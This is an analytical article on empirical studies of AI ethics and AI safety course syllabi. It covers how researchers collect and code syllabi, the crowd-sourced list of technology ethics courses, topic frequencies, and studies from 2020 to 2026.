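# Empirical analyses of AI ethics and AI safety course syllabi

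## What syllabus studies examine and where their syllabi come from

A syllabus study collects the documents that describe university courses and records their topics, readings, aims and forms of assessment. Education researchers commonly use the method to check what a curriculum requires. Since 2018, a number of computing researchers have applied it to courses on the ethics of technology and, increasingly, the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Universities were adding such courses quickly, and new teachers had little guidance on what to put in them.

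A teacher planning a course can use the results to see what colleagues elsewhere include and leave out. The teacher of an ethics course at fast.ai, which offers free training in machine learning, did something similar. On the course page, *Syllabus*, the teacher pointed to a shared spreadsheet of over 250 technology ethics syllabi to show how much such courses vary, and called cutting the material down to a reasonable length "very tough". Deans and governments want to know whether the people who will build AI systems are taught any ethics. For this reason, Garrett, Beard and Fiesler (2020) argued in *More Than “If Time Allows”* that industry and government need the information as much as universities do.

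Policymakers need to check what each percentage counts. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, cites three figures together. One study found ethics content in 12% of technical machine learning courses. Weichert and colleagues found that 33% of 250 degree programmes required a separate course on computing ethics. Barkhuff and Zegura, who also counted ethics taught inside technical courses, found some ethics requirement in 55% of 100 American bachelor's programmes. The 12% is a share of courses and the other two are shares of programmes, so a programme with no ethics in its machine learning courses could still be among the 55%.

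In 2020, Casey Fiesler, Natalie Garrett and Nathan Beard reported on 115 technology ethics syllabi, in which law and policy, privacy and surveillance were among the most frequent topics. In courses on AI alone, bias was the most frequent topic, and Garrett and colleagues found it in 87% of 31 syllabi. Technical courses mostly lack explicit ethics content. *Integrating ethics within machine learning courses* (Saltz, Skirpan and colleagues, 2019) found it in 12% of courses, and *How AI Ethics is Taught* (2026) found a similarly low share, with AI ethics in 83 of 955 AI-related syllabi from leading American universities. *Get out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education* (Javed, Nasir and colleagues, 2022) found that course content varies with the department that runs the course. Some syllabi cover catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI does harm on the scale of a society or of humanity,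 often under another heading.

### From a syllabus to a percentage

A full syllabus lists the course's title, department and level, the learning objectives (what students should be able to do by the end), a schedule of topics with readings, and the assignments with their share of the grade. The schedule is usually the most informative part. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) describes an undergraduate course whose schedule has one column for technical and societal topics, another for ethics topics and a third for assignments. Week 5 covers probabilistic modelling and the world's AI ethics guidelines, with an exercise in probabilistic reasoning. Week 13 is "AI Alignment and Existential Threats", and its other two columns are empty.

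Many of the documents studied are less detailed than a full syllabus. Garrett and colleagues had only a catalogue description for some of their technical courses, and *The Ethical Skills We Are Not Teaching* (2022) is based on a mixture of 503 course descriptions and syllabi. A catalogue description is too short to list fourteen weekly topics, so a topic's absence from it is weak evidence that the class doesn't cover it.

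To see how researchers turn a syllabus into a number, suppose a computer science department offers third-year students a six-week course called "AI and Society". The teacher's stated aims are for students to be able to explain how bias enters a data set and to evaluate a proposed regulation. Students are graded on an essay and a group project.

| Week | Topic | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What makes an action wrong? | Textbook chapter on duty and consequences |
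| 2 | Hiring software | News story about a biased recruiting tool |
| 3 | Facial recognition | Report on error rates by skin colour |
| 4 | Who owns your data? | Extract from European privacy law |
| 5 | Could we lose control of AI? | Chapter on superintelligence |
| 6 | Project presentations | None |

Researchers first have to collect syllabi, from public lists or university web pages, and then decide which to include. Javed and colleagues kept a course only if its syllabus was public, in English, and contained words such as "AI", "machine learning", "deep learning" or "data science". A word filter like this would keep a course called "AI and Society", but might well remove the same course if the teacher had written "algorithms" throughout.

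The researchers next extract the six schedule entries and the two aims, setting week 6 aside because it has no topic. They then need a codebook, a list of defined categories that they will apply to every syllabus in the same way. An entry might read, "Bias: unfair differences in how a system treats groups of people, including discrimination and fairness."

Coding means matching the extracts to the categories, which requires judgement. Week 1 is fairly clearly philosophy and week 2 bias. Facial recognition in week 3 could go under privacy, bias or law. Garrett and colleagues note this ambiguity in their own material, and they used readings, slides and notes, where they had them, to work out what the teacher meant. The report on error rates in week 3 suggests bias. Week 4 fits privacy and law equally well, so the codebook needs a rule on whether one class may carry two codes. If the codebook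 has a category for AI safety, week 5 makes the course count as teaching safety. Otherwise the coder will probably choose "future of AI", and readers of the finished study won't be able to tell that the class was about losing control.

Researchers also have to choose how to count topics, and most report the share of syllabi in which a topic appears at least once. By that measure, "AI and Society" counts once for bias and once for privacy, although it spends two weeks on bias and one on privacy. A seminar devoted wholly to bias would also count once for bias. The percentages therefore show how widely teachers include a topic, but very little about how long they spend on it.

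A percentage also depends on which courses are counted in its base. *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (2026), a study from outside ethics, rightly limits its table of learning objectives to the 12 courses whose objectives are public. Two of them list analysing AI ethics or responsibility as an objective. Counting courses without public objectives as courses without that objective would give a lower share from the same evidence.

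### Where the categories come from, and whether coders agree

Researchers can build their categories from the syllabi themselves, a procedure known as open coding. In Garrett and colleagues' study, two researchers read the material and noted topics freely, then wrote a codebook together, grouped related topics into broader categories and used the result to code every class. They left out other categories that they found in fewer than five syllabi. Open coding stays close to what teachers wrote and can turn up topics that nobody had thought to look for. But it makes studies harder to compare, because each team creates its own categories. A rise in "law and policy" from one study to another may only mean that the second team defined the category more broadly.

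In framework coding, researchers fix the categories beforehand, usually taking them from earlier work. Javed and colleagues classified course aims with Bloom's taxonomy, a standard scale in education that ranks learning objectives by the kind of thinking they demand (remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate, create). In the invented syllabus, explaining how bias enters a data set counts as "understand" and evaluating a regulation counts as "evaluate". *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) also uses a fixed scheme, a rubric that a language model applied to 24 syllabi. Fixed categories make it possible to compare syllabi across years and countries, but coders will find only what the framework covers. If it was designed around fairness and privacy, the curriculum will appear to be about fairness and privacy.

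Two people may apply the same categories differently, however those categories were developed. Garrett and colleagues discussed disagreements and edge cases until they reached consensus, which settles the codes but doesn't show readers how often the coders had differed. Other researchers have two people code the same syllabi separately and report how often their codes match.

A plain percentage flatters the coders when a topic is rare. Suppose that two people check 50 syllabi for AI safety. Both find it in 4, neither finds it in 40, and they split on the remaining 6, each having marked 3 that the other did not. They agree on 44 of 50, or 88%. But each marked only 7 syllabi, or 14%, and two people marking 14% at random would agree on about 76% of cases (0.14 × 0.14 for a shared yes, plus 0.86 × 0.86 for a shared no). A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

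kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. This is weaker than the raw figure of 88% suggests, and the difference is largest for topics that few syllabi mention, such as safety.

### Technology ethics, AI ethics and AI safety courses

The studies examine different kinds of courses, and their labels can mislead. A technology ethics course covers the ethics of computing in general and may spend one week on AI or none. An AI ethics course mainly covers the ethical and social questions that AI raises, such as biased decisions, automation at work or the uses of surveillance. An AI safety course is about preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because they fail, are misused or pursue goals that nobody intended. AI safety includes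 catastrophic risk, but also problems such as a self-driving car misreading a junction.

The three kinds of course overlap. A lecture on autonomous weapons would fit in any of them, and *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society*, a general introduction to AI, has a week on bias and fairness and, three weeks later, one on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Readers of the studies therefore need to know how each team decided which courses to count. Garrett and colleagues counted a class as a standalone AI ethics course if its main learning objectives concerned ethics, and they analysed technical courses with some ethics content separately. The word filter that Javed and colleagues used is much looser, since a general course on data and society could pass it by mentioning machine learning once.

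None of the studies described so far set out to collect AI safety courses. Their data include safety when an ethics teacher spends a week on it, or when a safety course is also labeled as ethics, as Columbia University's "AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy" was in 2018. A collection of ethics syllabi could easily miss a safety course that a computer science department lists as engineering.

### The crowd-sourced list

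Much of this research goes back to a single spreadsheet. In November 2017 the mathematician Cathy O'Neil wrote in a New York Times opinion article that academics were "asleep at the wheel" on the ethics of technology. She wanted universities to study, for example, hiring algorithms that seemed to filter out people with mental health disorders, because she thought technologists inside companies were in no position to criticise their own work. Academics who had been doing such work for years objected. On 16 November the philosopher Samir Chopra replied in *Contra Cathy O'Neil, The 'Ivory Tower' Does Not 'Ignore Tech'* (Chopra, 2017), quoting O'Neil's demands at length to answer them.

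Casey Fiesler, then an assistant professor of information science at the University of Colorado, responded by opening a shared spreadsheet that anyone could edit and asking people on Twitter to add courses and pass it along. Contributors entered each course's title, university, department, teacher and level, with a link to the syllabus if there was one. She invited technology-related ethics courses from any discipline, and even modules from larger courses, so the entries were varied. They included courses on video game ethics, engineering ethics and privacy law, and a biomedical ethics course whose teacher did research on care robots.

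The list grew fast at first, then slowed. It was only days old and held 57 courses when Boing Boing (2017), a popular technology and culture blog, publicised it on 20 November 2017. It had 202 by November 2018 and over 230 by August 2019, and Javed and colleagues counted 259 in January 2021. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, put the total at more than 300 and took this "plethora of courses" as a sign of a dramatic shift in how universities train computer scientists. The length of the list is poor evidence of such a shift, though one may well have happened. Contributors added old courses along with new ones, including an engineering ethics syllabus from 2005 and a Madrid course that had run since 2012, and publicity must explain a good deal of the early jump from 57 to 202.

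Several of the main studies drew on this list. Fiesler, Garrett and Beard took their 115 technology ethics syllabi from it. Garrett and colleagues then combined the AI courses among those 115 with courses from earlier work by Saltz and colleagues, which gave them 31 standalone ethics classes and 20 technical ones. A 2021 paper arguing that AI ethics teaching shuts out other disciplines surveyed 254 courses from the list, probably nearly all it held at the time, and labeled them all AI ethics. Javed and colleagues kept 123 of the 259 entries they found and added 43 courses through their own searches, which paid special attention to regions the list had neglected, for a total of 166.

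These samples overlap, sometimes heavily. When two studies both find that a topic is common, this may be partly because they include some of the same teachers' syllabi. The samples are also all biased towards teachers who volunteer their materials.

The list also cannot show how common ethics teaching is, because there is no reason to list a course without ethics. To measure that, researchers have to start from courses of every kind. Saltz and colleagues went through all 186 AI, machine learning and data science courses at 20 top-ranked American computer science programmes and found an ethics-related topic in 36. In *AI Ethics Education in India*, Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025) worked with 3,395 publicly accessible syllabi from computing courses.

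## Hand coding of 115 technology ethics syllabi in 2020

Much of what later writers say about the content of technology ethics courses comes from *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (Fiesler, Garrett and Beard, 2020). The study hand-coded 115 syllabi from the crowd-sourced list, recording each course's topics and intended learning outcomes. Weichert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *‘Do I Have to Take This Class?’*, still called it the most comprehensive review of existing computing ethics courses, but warned that it can't represent all curricula. Several later authors have misread its numbers, mostly by mistaking which courses a figure covers or what a category includes.

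The researchers described who teaches technology ethics using the list's basic details, such as department and instructor, for 202 courses. To study course content, they coded the syllabi of an overlapping set of 115 courses. Only 100 of those syllabi stated learning outcomes. The study's percentages are therefore out of 202, 115 or 100 courses.

They also contacted the instructors and let them opt out. The syllabi were already public, but a teacher who posts one for students or colleagues hasn't necessarily agreed to become a research subject. Teachers with thin or dated syllabi have more reason to opt out than teachers who are proud of theirs, so this option would tilt the sample a little further towards people who are happy to show their materials.

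Fiesler and her co-authors then made two codebooks, one for topics and one for learning outcomes. Classes on the same topic can have different learning outcomes. A class on copyright may aim to teach students the rules or to have them argue that the rules are bad, and you can't tell which from the schedule alone.

### Who teaches technology ethics

Of the 202 courses, 67 were based in computer science, 62 in information science (the study of how people and organisations create and use information) and 26 in philosophy. Fiesler and colleagues wrote that "most" were in computer science, but it was only the largest group, with 33% of the courses.

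Barkhuff, Borenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Improving Comprehensive Undergraduate Computing Ethics Education*, cite the study of 202 courses for the claim that computer science departments teach most technology ethics. Weichert and colleagues give the share as a "majority (58%)", which is what one gets by dividing 67 by 115, the number of coded syllabi, instead of by 202. They take this as evidence that computer science programmes are building ethics into their curricula. The correct share is about a third, which is much weaker support. Their own review of 250 programmes is far better evidence on the question, and it suggests the opposite, since 46% of the programmes offered no course on computing ethics.

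Barkhuff, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) make a looser version of the claim in *Towards a More Inclusive Curriculum*, saying that most of the courses came from either computer science or information science. The data support this version better, since the two fields together account for 129 of the 202 courses, or 64%. Some courses may be counted under both fields, but the overlap would have to be 28 courses for the combined share to fall to half.

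Philosophy was the most common discipline of the instructors' degrees. Weichert and colleagues count 40 courses whose teachers had a philosophy degree but only 26 based in philosophy departments, so at least 14 courses in other departments had a teacher trained in philosophy. A course listed under computer science may therefore be essentially a philosophy course, which makes the department a poor guide to the kind of ethics students will learn.

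Computing teachers themselves would mostly prefer to share the work. When Barkhuff and colleagues asked American computing educators who was best suited to teach ethics, 178 chose a team from several disciplines, 57 chose computing faculty alone and 11 chose only faculty from outside computing. (The 178 are 67% of respondents in the 2024 report and 72% in the 2025 one, apparently because the later figure leaves out 19 people who answered "other".)

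### Topics, and the effect of one category per topic

The table gives the main topic counts, with research ethics added because it comes up again below. Each number is a count of syllabi.

| Topic | Syllabi (of 115) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Law and policy | 66 | 57% |
| Privacy and surveillance | 61 | 53% |
| Philosophy | 61 | 53% |
| Inequality, justice and human rights | 59 | 51% |
| AI and algorithms | 55 | 48% |
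| AI and robots | 27 | 23% |
| Professional ethics | 25 | 22% |
| Research ethics | 16 | 14% |

The most common topic, law and policy, is missing from 49 of the 115 syllabi. Two students who had each passed a course called something like "Ethics and Technology" might therefore have studied few of the same topics.

The differences near the top of the table are too small to support firm conclusions, because the researchers assigned each topic to only one category. A coder had to count a class session on data protection law, for example, as either law or privacy. For most syllabi this choice doesn't affect the results, since the course has other sessions on both subjects and counts once in each category. It matters when the course has no other session on law or privacy.

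Suppose that three of the 66 law and policy syllabi were like this. Their one session on data protection is all they have on law, and they have nothing else on privacy. The counts then depend on where the coder puts that session:

| Where the session goes | Law and policy | Privacy and surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Law and policy | 66 | 61 |
| Privacy and surveillance | 63 | 64 |
| Both, if the rule allowed it | 66 | 64 |

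Three borderline syllabi out of 115 are enough to make privacy the leading topic. The rule is useful because it prevents one session from counting toward several topics and requires coders to decide what a class is mainly about. But the order of the first four topics is unreliable because they are within seven syllabi of each other.

AI's coverage is harder to measure than privacy's because the coding splits it between "AI and algorithms" (55 syllabi) and "AI and robots" (27). The counts don't show how many syllabi fall under both, so the total could be anywhere from 55 to 82, or 48% to 71% of the sample. At the upper end, the two categories combined would be the most widely taught subject, well ahead of law. Neither category counts AI safety separately. Dougherty, summarising the study, writes that topics cluster around law and policy, privacy and surveillance, and the social implications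 of AI and data science. That may well be right about AI, but it leaves out philosophy and inequality, which both have higher counts than either AI category.

Readers who look only at the category labels can also miss topics filed under them. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Among those in their final year or just graduated, 48% had no concern about their work being used for military purposes. The researchers suggest this is partly because students hadn't met the subject in class, since none of the 115 syllabi "addressed military applications of technology". The table has no row for military uses, but Fiesler and her co-authors filed wartime uses and autonomous weapons under "AI and robots", so some of those 27 syllabi did cover them. Garrett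 and colleagues, who reused some of the same syllabi, also mention autonomous weapons as a subject in many AI ethics courses. Abdalla and colleagues therefore need better evidence for their explanation, or a different one.

Dougherty makes a similar inference more carefully. He observes that the collection has no syllabi from courses on the theory of computation, the mathematical study of what computers can and cannot do, and offers this as one sign that ethics teaching has neglected the field. He calls the observation limited, but it is barely evidence, since the list was made for ethics courses.

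### Checking the topics against what teachers report

Between December 2022 and April 2023, Barkhuff and colleagues surveyed 318 computing educators in the United States, 262 of whom had taught some ethics, and compared the answers with the syllabus counts in the table.

Privacy ranked second in both the syllabi and the survey, while law ranked first in the syllabi but only 11th of 23 in the survey. The researchers attribute the difference in law's rank to course type. The syllabi came largely from standalone courses, while 73% of the surveyed teachers who had taught ethics did so inside a technical course, where law gets less attention. This is plausible, and the survey supports it, since teachers of standalone courses reported law more often. The "law and policy" category is also very broad, which probably raised its rank in the syllabi because more syllabi fit a broad category.

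The gap is widest for research ethics, which appeared in 14% of the syllabi but which 59% of the surveyed teachers said they covered. The type of course can't explain this, because teachers of standalone and integrated ethics gave nearly the same answer. Barkhuff and colleagues suggest that teachers cover research ethics without listing it on the syllabus, which would be a weakness of syllabus analysis. The gap could also come partly from teachers ticking survey items generously and partly from the one-category rule. The most popular research ethics item in the survey was data management, which 35% of teachers chose, and a coder might well have categorized a session on managing personal data as privacy. The survey can't separate these effects from topics that teachers covered but left off the syllabus.

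The two studies found similar overall figures for ethical theory: 57% of the surveyed teachers covered it, and 53% of the syllabi included philosophy. The same four theories were the most common in both, among them utilitarianism (judging acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare) and deontology (judging them by duties and rules). The gap is wider for comparable courses: 86% of teachers who mainly taught standalone courses, the kind in the syllabus collection, said they taught ethical theory. Either the surveyed teachers differ from those whose syllabi were collected, or a good deal of theory is taught in sessions that the schedule describes as something else.

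### What students should be able to do

The second codebook covers learning outcomes. Some outcomes were more common than others among the 100 syllabi that stated any, as the four below show. A syllabus could have several, so the counts total more than 100. The examples are illustrations, all about software that screens job applicants.

| Outcome | Syllabi (of 100) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | 71 | Assess whether the software treats older applicants fairly |
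| Spot issues | 36 | Notice that age could affect the scores at all |
| Create solutions | 21 | Redesign the software or the hiring process |
| Apply rules | 10 | Check the software against a professional code |

Critique is the only one of these outcomes that most syllabi named. Abdalla and colleagues describe the study as showing that most syllabi aim to teach students to recognise ethical issues, evaluate them and argue about them, but only 36 mentioned recognising issues. Some teachers may have thought this too obvious to state, since students need to notice a problem before they can critique it. Stated outcomes are also somewhat artificial, because many universities require them and teachers may write them to satisfy a committee.

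The low count for applying rules is more surprising, because professions such as medicine and engineering have long taught ethics partly through codes of conduct, and computing has codes too. Only 10 syllabi in the whole collection listed applying rules as an aim, so at least 15 of the 25 that covered professional ethics did not. Most teachers of those 25 courses apparently wanted students to think about professional duties without training them to follow a code.

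Abdalla and colleagues' survey gives some support to the worry that so much critique leaves students able to find fault but unable to do anything about it. Students ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among six job considerations. Of those who had some concern about a practice and had applied to a company involved in it, only 55% said that learning of the company's record made them less likely to apply for its jobs. The researchers also read ethics syllabi from the six institutions with the most respondents and found just one that explicitly treated students as future workers with moral responsibilities. The survey did not compare students who had taken different kinds of course, so these findings do not show that courses built around critique work worse than others. Many respondents also said they badly needed a job, which changing a syllabus would not address.

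The course aims also help clarify the role of philosophy. When Barkhuff and colleagues asked teachers to rank six learning outcomes, teachers put awareness of computing's good and bad effects on society first and knowledge of ethical theories last, even though more than half taught such theories. The researchers see a mismatch and suggest that teachers may feel unable to change the curriculum, or may include theory because it is in the textbook. But a teacher can use utilitarianism as a tool for critique without caring much whether students remember the name. If most teachers use it this way, the counts of 61 syllabi with philosophy and 71 with critique as an aim are consistent.

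### Variety or a common core

Fiesler and colleagues regarded the variety in the syllabi as useful. It gives teachers more ideas to draw on, and a course for future data analysts has good reason to differ from a seminar for philosophy students. The subject also changes quickly, so a fixed list of topics would soon be out of date. The study was meant partly to help teachers put ethics into technical courses, and a class on databases will need different material from a class on robotics. In an interview for Tan (2020), in *Ethics In Tech*, Fiesler said the ideal was to have both a required standalone course and ethics within other courses, because otherwise it is "very easy to think about ethics as something someone else does".

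One argument for a common core is that students usually take only one ethics course, so what they learn depends on which one they take. At the University of Colorado Boulder, where Fiesler teaches, computer science students in 2020 could meet their ethics requirement with any of five courses, according to Tan. The options included "Information Ethics and Policy" and "Philosophy and Society", and many had no particular focus on technology. Two students could meet the requirement and graduate with the same degree when only one of them had ever discussed privacy in class. Employers and regulators therefore can't tell from the requirement alone what a computing graduate has learned about ethics.

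Accreditation doesn't determine the content either. ABET, which accredits computing degrees in the United States, requires graduates to be able to make informed judgements on legal and ethical grounds, but it does not require an ethics course. Weichert and colleagues trace this to a change in 1997, when ABET began to emphasise what students learn over what universities teach. Accreditation still seems to affect whether students are taught any ethics. Barkhuff (2026) found in *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science* that accreditation was one of the main factors behind American programmes requiring ethics.

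A core of sorts now exists in the curriculum guidelines that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes with two partner organisations about once a decade. In the 2023 edition, ACM (2024) defines the core as the topics every graduate must know and says it kept them to a minimum. An undated ACM list, *SEP CS Core*, sets out the part on society, ethics and the profession. It includes privacy, methods of ethical analysis and the social effects of AI, all common in the 115 syllabi. It also includes intellectual property, sustainability, technical writing and seven items on professional ethics, a topic that only 22% of the syllabi covered.

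The mismatch on professional ethics may arise because teachers on the crowd-sourced list neglect something graduates need, or because the professional societies, which wrote the codes, overrate it. The syllabus counts don't show which explanation is right, because they measure how many teachers chose a topic, not whether students benefit from it. A core curriculum based on the most frequent topics would only standardize what 115 volunteers already teach.

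In practice the two positions conflict less than they seem to. The guidelines' *Body of Knowledge* allots 18 of the 270 core hours in a computer science degree to society, ethics and the profession. A course that meets for three hours a week over fourteen weeks has 42 hours. Even if a department put all 18 hours into one standalone course, the teacher would still have 24 hours, more than half the course, to fill as they liked.

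## Hand coding of AI ethics courses before and after ChatGPT

Courses devoted to AI should respond to new technology faster than general courses on the ethics of computing. Comparing AI ethics syllabi from before and after November 2022 can test this, because that is when OpenAI released ChatGPT and generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request) came into wide use. Garrett and colleagues hand-coded courses from before 2020. Kerrie Hooper, a doctoral candidate in engineering and computing education at Florida International University, did the same for courses from 2023 to 2025. The two studies used different courses, categories and units of counting, so their results support only modest conclusions about change.

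### Standalone courses before 2020

Garrett and colleagues analysed 31 standalone courses from 22 American universities. Saltz and colleagues had found 36 courses with ethics content, but these included the 20 technical courses, so at most 16 of the standalone courses came from that set. At least 15 must therefore have come from the crowd-sourced list.

The paper gives only percentages, from which the counts below follow.

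| Topic | Syllabi (of 31) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 27 | 87% |
| Automation and robots | 22 | 71% |
| Law and policy | 17 | 55% |
| Philosophy and morality | 14 | 45% |
| Consequences of algorithms | 14 | 45% |
| Privacy | 10 | 32% |
| Future of AI | 8 | 26% |
| History of AI | 6 | 19% |

All but four of the AI ethics courses had a session on bias. In the 115 technology ethics syllabi, the most common topic, law and policy, appeared in only 57%. AI ethics courses therefore seem to have had a common core that technology ethics courses lacked. The bias category is broad, though, and also covers discrimination, fairness and inequality.

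The "automation and robots" category is even more mixed, covering automation's effects on jobs and the economy, decisions by self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, and debates about whether robots should have rights. Teachers often discussed robots and the future of work together, which is presumably why the researchers kept them in one category. The 71% is therefore an upper limit on the share of courses that covered job losses, and the true share may be much lower.

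Privacy was coded in only 32% of syllabi, whereas Fiesler and her co-authors found it in 53% of technology ethics syllabi. Garrett and colleagues note that privacy also came up in sessions on bias, regulation and automation, so some of the difference is probably due to how sessions were coded. They warn against treating the percentages as a strong signal of each topic's importance. The order of topics in the middle of the table is unreliable, as it was in the technology ethics counts, but privacy was coded in 17 fewer syllabi than bias, a gap too large for borderline sessions to explain.

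Only two of the 31 syllabi named a traditional ethical theory such as utilitarianism, though courses may have covered theories that their schedules didn't list. The 14 courses under philosophy mostly dealt with questions about AI itself, including human responsibility, how to build morals into machines and whether AI threatens human existence.

### Ethics inside technical courses

The 20 technical courses, from 12 universities, covered a much narrower range of ethical topics. Bias, fairness and privacy were by far the most common. Some syllabi listed only "ethics", without specifying topics.

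Garrett and colleagues suggest that these three topics may be common because machine learning researchers often treat them as mathematical concepts. A teacher can define fairness as approving the same share of loan applications from men and women, then have students test a model against that definition. Three of the technical courses also taught differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much a system can reveal about any one person in its training data. It's much harder to write such an exercise about who should regulate AI.

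Students may learn a definition of fairness but lose sight of the situation in which it is applied. For example, a lender's model can approve equal shares of men and women for loans they can't repay. Garrett and colleagues make the general point by citing Andrew Selbst and others, who found that even fairness researchers tend to focus on a model's inputs and outputs and leave out its social setting. Garrett and colleagues see no reason why technical courses couldn't cover more of the topics taught in standalone ethics courses. However, most of the technical syllabi only named their topics, so some teachers may already have been discussing the social setting.

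Most technical courses covered ethics in the last two classes. One mentioned it on the first day, and another listed it without a date, as something to discuss "if time allows", a phrase the paper uses in its title. A topic at the end of term is the easiest to drop when a course runs late. This order can make sense, though, because students need to know how a classifier works before they can measure its bias. The finding is based on fewer than 20 courses, because catalogue descriptions don't include schedules, and the paper doesn't report exactly how many courses had one.

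Garrett and colleagues are fairly generous to these teachers, whose courses were unusual in mentioning ethics at all. They also describe a partial solution to the shortage of time. Some teachers built technical exercises around social problems, under the name "technology for social good", so that students practised the same skills while thinking about the effects of what they made. This takes no extra class time, but it depends on the teacher raising awkward questions, because a project with a worthy purpose can still go wrong.

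### What the early courses left out

Garrett and colleagues compared their topics with Thilo Hagendorff's taxonomy of published AI ethics guidelines to look for gaps. Only one course mentioned accessibility, meaning whether people with disabilities can use a system. Gender bias in AI systems was a common topic, but no syllabus specifically mentioned the lack of diversity among the people who build them.

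The third omission was sustainability. The researchers wrote that it was missing from both the syllabi and the guidelines, so comparing the two could not have revealed it. They added it because they expected the computing power behind AI to become a growing environmental problem. However, they also list sustainability among the topics that appeared once in the technical courses, so it seems to have been missing only from the standalone courses.

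### Twenty-four syllabi from 2023 to 2025

The environment is a central concern of *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education* (Hooper, 2026). Hooper chose syllabi from 2023 onwards because the growth of generative AI had drawn attention to its electricity use. According to figures Hooper cites, data centres' power demand roughly doubled during 2023, from 2,688 to 5,341 megawatts.

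In the summer of 2025, Hooper searched Google for "AI ethics course", "AI ethics syllabus" and "AI ethics curriculum" and went through the first ten pages of results for each. Hooper included only syllabi that came from accredited universities and stated their year, department and institution, and excluded open online courses and professional training. This left 24 syllabi, 22 of them from universities in the top American category for research activity. Google tends to rank well-known institutions highly, so small colleges had little chance of appearing.

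Fourteen of the courses were outside science and engineering. Hooper's text gives 16 undergraduate and 8 graduate courses, but the paper's list of syllabi has 18 and 6. By that list, all six graduate courses were in science and engineering, so any difference between departments could equally be due to level of study.

Hooper sorted the topics with a framework from Tuovinen and Rohunen (2021), in *Teaching AI Ethics to Engineering Students*. They had devised it while planning a new eight-week course at the University of Oulu in Finland, and it arranges topics along two scales. One runs from philosophy to technology, because engineers need to understand AI systems and also to reason about them. The other runs from practice to theory. Practical guidance is useful at once but goes out of date, and theory lasts longer. Crossing the two scales gives four categories:

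| | Philosophy | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Theory** | Timeless Foundations: established ethical concepts and theories | Beyond the Horizon: possible future AI and its ethics |
| **Practice** | Practical Guidance: applied principles and guidelines | Here and Now: current and near-future uses and their problems |

Tuovinen and Rohunen used the diagram to check whether a course was balanced. They drew a bubble around the topics they planned to teach, and if it stretched far in one direction, that was a reason to consider adding something on the other side. This check only requires placing topics approximately. Hooper used the framework to classify other people's courses, which required putting every topic into one of the four boxes.

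Hooper then marked which topics concerned the social effects of AI and which concerned its environmental effects. Each topic counted once per syllabus.

| Category | All topics | Social | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Here and Now | 127 | 112 (88%) | 8 (6%) |
| Practical Guidance | 93 | 70 (75%) | 1 (1%) |
| Timeless Foundations | 56 | 8 (14%) | 0 |
| Beyond the Horizon | 9 | 4 (44%) | 0 |

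Of the 285 topics, 9 were environmental, or about 3%. The share of courses is uncertain, because the nine topics might come from nine different syllabi or from a single one with separate entries on energy, water, mining and so on. Between 1 and 9 of the 24 courses therefore listed an environmental topic, and at least 15, or 63%, listed none. This supports Hooper's main conclusion that the environment is marginal in these syllabi.

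The table's contrast between environmental and social effects is less meaningful than it looks, because Hooper's social category covers about a dozen subjects, including privacy, transparency, bias, labour, health and the economy, while the environment is a single subject. Comparing the environment with one social subject, such as labour, would have been more useful.

Eight of the nine environmental topics were under Here and Now, which Hooper takes to mean that teachers present the environment as a current issue and seldom as part of responsible practice or ethical theory. The codebook may have produced much of this pattern. It lists positive principles such as fairness as signs of Practical Guidance, and negative effects such as algorithmic bias as signs of Here and Now. Classes called "Fair hiring algorithms" and "Biased hiring algorithms" could therefore be coded differently even if they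 used the same slides. Teachers usually bring up the environment through negative effects such as emissions or water use, which the codebook places under Here and Now. The absence of environmental topics under Beyond the Horizon means very little, because that category has only nine topics in total. At the overall rate of 3%, a group of nine would contain no environmental topics about three times in four.

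Hooper (2026) is more hopeful in the conference abstract, saying that the prominence of social and environmental topics under Here and Now shows an "emerging awareness" of how AI affects communities and ecosystems. Eight topics across 24 courses are weak support for that claim, and the paper's own conclusion fits the evidence better.

One researcher did most of the coding, and a second, with doctoral-level expertise, reviewed and confirmed it. They agreed on at least 70% of the coding and settled the remaining differences by discussion. This is a weaker check than having two people code separately, because a reviewer who can see the first person's answer is more likely to accept it. If the figure covers all 285 topics, the two may at first have disagreed on as many as 85. Most of the disagreement was probably over the four categories. The environmental count is probably the most reliable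 result, because words like "energy" and "climate" are easy to spot.

### Evidence of change since 2022

Hooper and Lunn (2024), in *Exploring AI Ethics Syllabi Through NLP Cluster Analysis*, directly compared syllabi from before and after ChatGPT, counting 2023 and later as after. They gathered 45 AI ethics syllabi, mostly through online searches with a few from the crowd-sourced list, and used software to group the topics. They report that topics changed and show each period's topics in a figure, but they don't measure how much the topics differed or give the number of syllabi from each period.

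A difference in wording between the two groups isn't enough to establish a change, because any two sets of syllabi will contain different words, especially if the sets are small. Hooper and Lunn could have shuffled the 45 syllabi at random into two groups of the same sizes many times, and checked whether the real split produced a bigger difference than the random ones. The split between before and after ChatGPT is also imprecise, because a teacher whose course began in January 2023 may have finished the syllabus before ChatGPT came out.

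The most prominent terms across all the syllabi were data, bias, privacy and fairness. Three of the four match the leading topics in Garrett and colleagues' technical courses, which suggests continuity. But the ranking combines both periods, so a topic could rank highly because of the older syllabi alone. Hooper mentions a second paper with Lunn, *Values in Education* (2024), which also noted changes in topics after ChatGPT and called for more attention to global effects and sustainability.

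The alternative is to set Garrett and colleagues' results beside Hooper's and look for differences. The two studies don't match well:

| | Garrett and colleagues | Hooper |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone syllabi | 31 | 24 |
| Period | Before 2020 | 2023 to 2025 |
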